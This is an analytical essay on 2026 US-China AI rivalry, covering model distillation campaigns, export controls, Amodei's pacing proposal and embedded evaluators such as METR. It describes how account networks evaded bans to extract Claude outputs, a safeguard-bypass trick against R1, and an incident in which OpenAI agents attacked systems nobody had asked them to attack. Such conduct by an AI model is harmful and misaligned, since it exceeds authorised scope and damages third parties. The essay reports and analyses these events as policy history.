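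| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents |

Anthropic described how the first three campaigns worked. The labs bought access from resellers, who spread requests across networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced the step-by-step training material that some companies hide. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

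The company traced the accounts mainly through internet addresses and other data attached to requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It was highly confident in its attributions. DeepSeek, the company that most alarmed Washington, accounted for less than 1% of the February total, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival gained. A small, well-chosen collection can be useful. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build a set of 10,750 examples for further training an Alibaba model. Reuters found this case by reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne.

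Anthropic used its findings to defend export controls, which Donald Trump had moved to loosen at the end of 2025 by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. It argued that people were wrong to treat China's progress as proof that the controls had failed, because much of that progress came from American models. It also argued that controls limit copying, because distillation on this scale needs advanced chips. The second argument is sensible, since a lab needs chips to train on whatever it collects. The first could be used to explain away any result, because Anthropic could credit the controls when Chinese models are weak and blame cheating when they are strong. Anthropic needs to specify what evidence would show that the controls had failed.

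The accusations brought American rivals together. Anthropic said it was sharing technical warning signs with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. On the day it published its figures, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded in 2023, issued a brief on how to distinguish authorised from hostile distillation (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). According to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the group to share details of how to deal with the attacks. This coordination was easy because each company benefits from knowing which accounts to block, and none has to hold back a model of its own.

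### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

By May 2026, Anthropic had combined its concerns about chips and distillation in a single strategy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It said the lead was narrow because of China's talented researchers, gaps in the export controls, and distillation. Anthropic thought America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted on the export controls and distillation.

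In the first scenario, America does so. By 2028 its models are one to two years ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. When an American lab makes a large advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for the technology. Most of the world runs on American AI. American software is harder to attack, and the government can use its advantage to bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade.

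In the second scenario, America leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than America does, including in its military. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap computing and adequate models in poorer countries, and Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure.

America still has slightly better models in that second scenario, much as it did when Anthropic was writing. So for Anthropic, a lead of a few months is not enough. That view would justify pushing for a larger lead even when no Chinese lab was about to overtake the American ones.

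Anthropic asked the government to:

1. close the gaps in chip controls, by spending more on enforcement against smuggling and restricting both Chinese access to data centres abroad and sales of chipmaking equipment
2. deter distillation, perhaps with a law clarifying that such attacks are illegal, and make it easier for American labs to share intelligence with one another and the government
3. promote the export of American AI, so that Chinese companies have fewer markets in which to compete on price

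The request about data centres shows how Anthropic's concerns had grown. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use from another country, and the *Financial Times* had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asia. In 2025, Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he worried less about companies renting chips this way than buying them, because the provider could cut off access at once, but that he wanted the renting to stop eventually.

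Anthropic had better evidence for its emphasis on chips than Amodei had in 2025. It cited an analysis suggesting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese labs had also named the chip shortage as a main constraint. This evidence supports the claim that controls slow China down, but it does not rule out the Brookings argument that they also encourage efficiency.

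The company also gave a safety reason for wanting a large lead. It argued that if the two countries were level, labs would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments might hesitate to regulate. It was particularly worried about safety practices at Chinese labs. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety tests as of the previous year. CAISI, the American government's testing body, had found that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

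This part of the argument also appears in Amodei's 2025 plan, but the paper omits the plan's step in which America gives up part of its lead for safety. Anthropic saw the lead as leverage and as time to make rules. It supported safety talks with Chinese experts and thought they would go best if America was well ahead. The following month it wrote that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, but none of its three requests in May would have done much to make such verification possible.

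The first scenario is also unattractive to China because it comes close to the worst outcome in the ranking, where one side falls behind while the other keeps going. Chinese leaders who expect America to use its advantage this way have good reason to catch up before they negotiate. Anthropic argues that a large lead would give America something to bargain with. It could, but the measures used to secure that lead might also persuade China that America does not want a bargain.

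### From company complaints to a government advisory

The White House took up the labs' complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese groups of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns and said the copies could appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But he conceded that they did not reproduce the originals' full abilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

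The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed world-class results. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distilled American models. Some American executives were less indignant. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out that the accusations were ironic because Anthropic had trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission.

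China's Ministry of Commerce replied publicly on 27 July, calling the accusations baseless and accusing America of a double standard, asserting that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also asked for more dialogue on AI. The Georgetown University centre that translated the statement observed that the ministry was denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils.

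The ministry's main evidence was that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, leaving little time for copying. This evidence is weaker if MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day. The complaint about double standards is stronger, since American companies do build on Chinese work. Hsiao (2026) described prominent American developers making products from open Chinese models in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But those developers used models that their makers had chosen to publish, whereas Anthropic had refused to sell to the labs it accused.

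Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu the same month, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reported. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that, according to the agencies, Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short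 pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agencies also said MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million, because the figure left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation. They may be right, but most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original V3 and R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. Some variants of GPT-4 were available early enough to have helped with the originals.

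The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the government had directed the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies advised American labs to share intelligence and to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a company could do this to an innocent customer, who would have no way of knowing. The practice could also make outsiders less able to trust their measurements, although the agencies wanted companies to tell safety researchers about any changes.

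### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

There is now good evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Some of it comes from the developers themselves, including papers in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training data. It is far less certain how much this contributed to the developers' progress.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who has long accused China of theft, called it "part of the reason" in a comment quoted by Just Security.

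Chinese accounts also differ. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) credited homegrown innovation for China's progress in AI and cited a Chinese company's paper on handling long texts, which won a prize at a leading conference that received more than 8,300 submissions. But Anthropic's May paper quoted a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that Chinese labs depended on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

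The prize is good evidence that Chinese labs can innovate, and the fraudulent accounts are good evidence that some of them copy, but neither shows how much innovation and copying each contributed to their progress. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would be a better test. A Chinese lab could do this with its own data, but has little reason to publish the result. American labs can see what leaves their systems, but not what a rival does with it. For now, it is safer to conclude that copying is one factor, and probably an important one, than to call it the main reason.

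How much Chinese labs depend on American models affects the case for slowing down. If they depend heavily on them, they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down, so America would lose less of its lead than Amodei feared in 2025. If they rely mostly on their own ideas, they could keep going and overtake America. Leaders who insist that China is copying their models therefore weaken one of their own arguments against slowing down, unless they think China has learned enough to continue alone.

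### Copying, theft and independent discovery

Politicians often call distillation theft, which makes it easy to confuse with hacking. The Washington Examiner, for example, wrote of foreign groups "cracking into" American networks, although the labs had mostly described people using fraudulent accounts to get answers. A June report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguished distillation from industrial espionage and from efforts to obtain more computing power. A rival can also reach the same result through its own research, as Amodei thought DeepSeek had largely done with R1.

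| How the rival catches up | What it gets from the leader | What might slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers, which it still has to train on | Checking customers, detecting suspicious patterns, hiding reasoning, releasing the best models to fewer people |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Computer security, physical security, counterintelligence |
| Independent discovery | At most, the knowledge that something is possible | Limits on its chips, or an agreement |

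Even a perfectly secure data centre can't prevent distillation, which uses the answers a model gives to customers, and turning away Chinese customers doesn't stop a spy with access to the weights. Chip controls have some effect on all three routes, which helps explain why Amodei keeps bringing them up, but they work slowly and indirectly against someone who has already stolen the model.

The law gives labs less help against distillation than the word "theft" implies. LawAI, a research institute, found that copyright, patent and trade secret law all fit distillation poorly. Copyright in a model's answers would give labs control over text they did not write. Trade secret law requires reasonable secrecy, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. After the accusation against Alibaba, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation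 either. So Anthropic's request that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal was closer to a request for a new law.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supported targeted government help because companies probably could not close the gaps in enforcement alone. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warned against acting hastily, since researchers everywhere also use distillation for legitimate work. A broad ban could hurt them while the resellers found new routes. Zuckerberg goes much further and wants the law to protect distillation.

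### What belief in leakage changed

Altman promised faster releases after R1, but in response to competition rather than copying. OpenAI asked for broader chip controls in March 2025, two months after it first complained of distillation. Lehane justified the request by citing America's narrow lead, so the timing alone does not show that copying was the reason. OpenAI's clearest responses to copying were to open an investigation with Microsoft, try to block suspicious accounts, and work with American rivals.

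By 2026, the copying of models had given Amodei a new justification for the chip controls he already wanted. It was also one reason Anthropic had stopped selling to Chinese-owned firms. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these measures too, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would want to know how easily a cheaper rival could copy its products.

Google joined the effort against distillation, and Hassabis proposed his standards organisation five months after Google reported attempts to clone Gemini. He said he was worried about dangerous models and a race to the bottom, so the timing is no reason to think that copying prompted the proposal. Musk's xAI also had an interest in stopping distillation, since the security agencies listed Grok among DeepSeek's targets. Zuckerberg, unlike the others, moved towards more sharing.

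None of these leaders responded to the copying by proposing a joint slowdown with China, although Anthropic's 2028 paper supported talks on safety. Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development, which kept export controls, came in the same month as the security agencies' advisory, but the timing is not evidence that the advisory prompted it.

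## The September 2026 proposal to slow down and the replies to it

Four days after the security agencies issued their advisory, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to increase the capabilities of their models more gradually so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing, a word he took from the AI workers' July petition. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

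In January, Amodei said at Davos that he would prefer a slower pace. Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible at the time, because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September he was still worried about autocracies but thought democracies had some room to slow down.

He published the essay days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. The controversy may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had already raised the idea of a conditional slowdown in June, so the essay was not just a hasty answer to Coxon.

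### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was a security incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar flaws could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had also had incidents, though less severe ones.

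The two reasons are stronger together. If models improved slowly, developers would have time to correct misbehaviour, and if models behaved well, fast improvement would be less alarming.

Amodei still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

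This is a good argument about laboratory research, but Amodei also wants the extra time for public debate about how society should use AI. Legislators could have used extra time in 2023 for that debate. Engineers could also have started earlier on ways for developers to check one another's compliance, some of which can be developed without an advanced model to study.

His argument also leaves little room for error, because a slowdown has to start after models become informative but before they become dangerous, and he forecasts that one serious danger could arrive within a year.

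### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
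2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other labs. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

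Puel described this as the first time a lab had committed to unilateral measures, though modest ones. But Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was also unilateral, and it went much further, since a company could let evaluators in and still build as fast as before.

A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know what those rivals are doing, and evaluators working inside them could find out. This is why Amodei called evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. But the evaluators would have to report what they saw in enough detail for a competitor to rely on it, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep those details private.

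The limits on progress are the least developed part of the plan. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out that the industry first had to agree on what to limit, which could be model capabilities, how companies allocate their computing power, or how they divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones. OpenAI's founders were a little more specific in 2023, when they suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year. Amodei's word "unchecked" also allows fast progress if someone is checking it.

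Companies would need the government's help even to discuss some of these limits, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Leicht added that the government would eventually have to write the industry's agreement into law, so that no company could back out. He thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Altman replied the day the essay appeared. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He did not mention limits on progress or an agreement with China.

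OpenAI had gone further in other statements. A week earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Gibson reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development, and that the company had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. These reports are better evidence of OpenAI's position than Altman's short post, though considering a slowdown did not commit the company to one.

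Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, but his endorsement included no promise about xAI.

Musk's record is a reason to want one. In March 2023, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked every lab to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. He founded xAI the same year, and it later built models much more powerful than GPT-4. He could have done both without hypocrisy, because the other labs didn't pause, and someone who preferred a joint pause might reasonably decide to compete once it was clear there wouldn't be one. But someone who only wanted time to catch up with OpenAI would have been just as willing to sign.

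Constantin and Gibson named Altman and Musk as Amodei's supporters, but not Hassabis, who had stopped running Google DeepMind day to day the month before. His row in the table below is based on his remarks at Davos in January and his proposal in July.

| Leader | Slower progress | Outsiders checking the labs | Agreement among companies | Agreement with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Proposed it | Committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators | Proposed standards and limits | Proposed trying, if compliance can be verified |
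| Altman | Agreed | Promised to match Anthropic | Not in his post | Not in his post |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | No specific promise | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| Hassabis (earlier in 2026) | Would probably support a pause that everyone joined | Proposed testing before release | Standards body could coordinate a slowdown | Said a pause would need international collaboration |

The value of these endorsements as evidence of concern about safety depends partly on which rule the companies would have to follow. Labs that are behind could catch up with the leader if every lab had to stop at the same level of capability, but not if they all had to improve at the same reduced rate. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like a common rate than a common ceiling. A rival that accepted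 a common rate would be agreeing to stay behind Anthropic, which would be strong evidence of concern about safety. Altman and Musk did not endorse any particular rule, so neither gave up the chance to overtake Anthropic.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei setting the pace at all. He agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it, had just reported two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should police itself. Amodei can fairly reply that he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. But Constantin reported that Amodei wanted governments only to permit safety discussions between competitors, not necessarily to take part in them. Karpf's objection is strongest against these discussions, because a few companies could agree on rules that suited them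 with nobody representing the public.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about education and AI, reports that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Amodei warned, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He thought those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

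This limit makes the size of the lead very important. Suppose America is six months ahead and slows down enough to lose a year. If China keeps its pace, it will end up six months ahead. If America first extends its lead to 18 months, it can lose the same year and still be six months ahead.

Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but Anthropic estimated in May that America's lead over China might be only several months. If so, America would lose its lead during a slowdown that long unless it also held China back.

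He therefore wanted Washington to stop sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and make it harder for Chinese developers to use data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also wanted action against distillation. If companies and the government did this well, he expected it to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). But he acknowledged that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

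The plan is consistent from an American point of view, since the controls provide the time needed for the slowdown, but it looks much worse from China's. If China slowed down voluntarily while the controls stayed in place, both would hold it back, and the country asking for its cooperation would be trying to get further ahead.

Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Shultz accused him of agitating for an AI cold war.

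### How China replied

China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer reported. Stan, citing the state-run newspaper Global Times, wrote that the commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But Global Times dated the ministry's statement to a few days before the essay and described it as a reply to American accusations of distillation. The ministry was probably not answering Amodei, although its complaint applies to much of what he proposed.

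Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three experts about it. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's language "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". He thought Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that global pacing depended on China while seeking restrictions to slow China's development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models, which compete with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that when people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and its valuation.

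Xiao and Liu are right that Anthropic stands to gain, since it competes with the Chinese developers and was about to ask investors for money. But a commercial motive explains the restrictions on China better than it explains the rest of the plan. A company that cared only about beating Chinese competitors would have little reason to propose limits on its own progress, or to let outsiders publish what they found in its offices. Amodei had also been arguing for tighter chip controls since before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition a widespread worry.

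Xiang's charge of contradiction is more serious. Countries can negotiate with a rival while restricting what they sell to it, as America did in the 1970s when it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. But those agreements left the two sides roughly equal, whereas Amodei hoped to widen America's lead. China could accept limits that also applied to America much more easily than being permanently behind.

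*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tries to resolve this problem. It argues that China would never agree to a deal that left it permanently in second place, so America should threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that restrains both countries. The controls would then become a bargaining tool, and America would have to be willing to relax them in return for verified restraint. If it kept them whatever China did, China would have no reason to make concessions over them.

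Singer was less pessimistic about Beijing's first reaction. He thought it probably reflected China's relations with America, particularly its fierce opposition to any containment of its economy. China might change its mind if its own companies began to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their models. Amodei had asked for that kind of evidence in 2025, and it would persuade Chinese officials more than a warning from an American chief executive who wants to restrict their supply of chips.

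### Would slowing down help China?

Many American critics had the opposite worry. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's instinct to win the race. According to Leicht and Singer, Trump had indicated that he was not interested in pacing. Leicht also warned that not every frontier lab had joined the consensus, and that if one major developer kept going, the world could face almost as much risk as it would without a slowdown.

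Amodei's main answer to the concern that slowing down would hand China the lead is to limit the slowdown to the time America has to spare. That works if America can measure its lead accurately and the lead does not shrink suddenly. Neither is certain, since a country might not learn that its rival is ahead until the rival releases a model. A cautious government would want to keep a large margin, which would leave less time for safety.

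Another answer is that Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. But Amodei also wants to stop the copying. If he succeeds, Chinese labs would lose a source of progress, but a later American slowdown would no longer slow them by leaving them less to copy.

Bauschard accepted that America could not simply stop while China continued, but asked what it was supposed to lead in. One country might have the best frontier model while the other has better robots, more factories or more people using AI. He thought a lead mattered when it changed what one country could do to the other. A cyberweapon the other side could not defend against would do that, but a better benchmark score might not. This distinction is useful because a slowdown might move America down a leaderboard without making it much less secure.

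He also thought that a very large American lead could itself be dangerous, because Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. If so, the largest possible lead is not the safest, and Amodei's plan to widen the lead over three to five years carries a risk that he left out of his calculations.

Bauschard also accused Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would be an obedient weapon. This is not quite fair, because Amodei mentioned both possibilities. He expected Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI, and he feared military domination if they kept control.

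Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Amodei was asking for too little. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a December response to Amodei's second essay, he argued that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he concluded that an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted America to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he wanted America to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

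Lifland and Amodei thus disagree mostly about how much time alignment research needs. America's lead might provide enough time if the research takes a year or two, but a two-year lead would help little if it takes ten. Lifland's plan would let China see that America was holding back, but the pause would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

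Trump and Xi Jinping met later in September and agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Shultz noted that Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner. The two governments planned an exchange for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

The agreement went further than the talks Amodei described in early 2025, in which American officials had found little interest from China, but it did not require either country to slow down. An incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American computers. The American government would need to find out quickly whether China had ordered the attack, and it would be less likely to retaliate by mistake if it could ask and had some reason to believe the answer. Regular contact might also build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need, but it would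 not show either side how fast the other was developing its models. Singer described the science of verification as nascent.

### Amodei's December post

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that "we should do it" if a truly global, verifiable pause included China (林, 2026, *不單方暫停AI 阿莫代：除非中國也停*). He called the chance of China joining "very low" but said "we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*).

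Amodei also answered critics of Anthropic's record on legislation. Bullock had complained that the only federal bill the company had supported contained none of the proposals in Amodei's essay. Amodei listed five kinds of rule that Anthropic would back: internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods to slow the self-improvement loop, and safety checkpoints to control the pace of development. He took responsibility for a leaked October draft of a federal safety bill that would have overridden many state laws, and admitted he had not read it closely at the time. He now argued that federal law should set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

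Amodei thought a global slowdown was more realistic than a pause. Democracies would constrain China with chip controls, action against distillation and better security at their labs. He also expected China to slow down somewhat voluntarily, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. That is possible, but the party might restrict what chatbots can discuss with the public while still funding the most capable systems for the army and the security services.

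He still saw room for limited agreements between America and China, such as a crisis hotline and a ban on the most dangerous military uses of AI, including biological weapons. His interest in a hotline suggests he did not think the September channel was enough. According to both 林 and 정 (2026), in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, he estimated that these measures together could give safety researchers at least one or two more years. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne applied the same estimate to a global pause. The difference matters because a pause, unlike the controls, would need China's consent.

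Six days earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He still thought a pause was very unlikely, but he no longer treated every pause as undesirable. A verified pause that included China would largely resolve his November objection about authoritarian states. But his other two objections, which concerned AI's benefits and the possibility of building it safely, would apply equally to a global pause. He presumably decided that the added safety was worth the delay.

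His opposition to an American pause follows from the odds he gave. If "very low" means a 5% chance that China would join, then by the formula for the four outcomes, slowing down first is the better choice only when the gain from everyone slowing, compared with racing alone, is more than 19 times the loss from being left behind. Few people who fear a Chinese lead would accept that the ratio is that high. Lifland could object that an American pause might itself make China more willing to join.

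A conditional offer avoids most of this risk, since America would pause only once it could verify that China was pausing too. Making the offer has little downside and might reveal whether China is interested. But China would want to know what happens to the chip controls if it accepts, and Amodei presented them as a way to slow China down, not as something to trade.

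## What the companies did in the three months after the proposal

Anthropic did more to slow itself down that autumn than its rivals, though it also released its strongest models yet and sold shares to the public. OpenAI let in outside assessors, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised. There is much less evidence of restraint by Google and xAI.

| Company | Its leader on slowing down | Restraint by early December | Competition in the same months |
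|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing | Took in evaluators, postponed a training run, held back some releases, adopted a 14-day wait | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, listed on the Nasdaq |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised evaluators | Signed agreements with four assessors, postponed its share sale | Released new versions of Astra, sought at least $30 billion |
| Google | Hassabis, its former chief, had favoured a pause that everyone joined | Signed the White House accord | Built Gemini 4 |
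| xAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the White House accord | Worked on Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 |

### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, Donald Trump met with the industry's leaders and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

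Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. In Basu's summary, the companies would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

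The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised embedded evaluators. It was a bigger change for Musk, who had agreed with Amodei without promising anything specific, and for Zuckerberg, who does not share the others' wish for a joint slowdown. Their companies had now pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Still, signing was easy because the president wanted the accord, every big American competitor was signing too, and nobody would enforce it.

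In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the steps advocated in the accord were similar to the first of his own three steps, embedded evaluators. He did not say the same of his second step, in which industry and democratic governments would jointly govern the pace of AI.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first team with employee-like access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a given fact falls into one.

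In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be expert and independent, and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

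The Accenture arrangement involves the most money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each partner expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, though that expectation is not binding. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than METR to publish bad news about a leading model.

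METR might have gained much of its access without any campaign for pacing, because it was already working closely with Anthropic when the October announcement expanded the relationship. It had been reviewing the company's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff finished a three-week search for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR staff began an assessment at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay.

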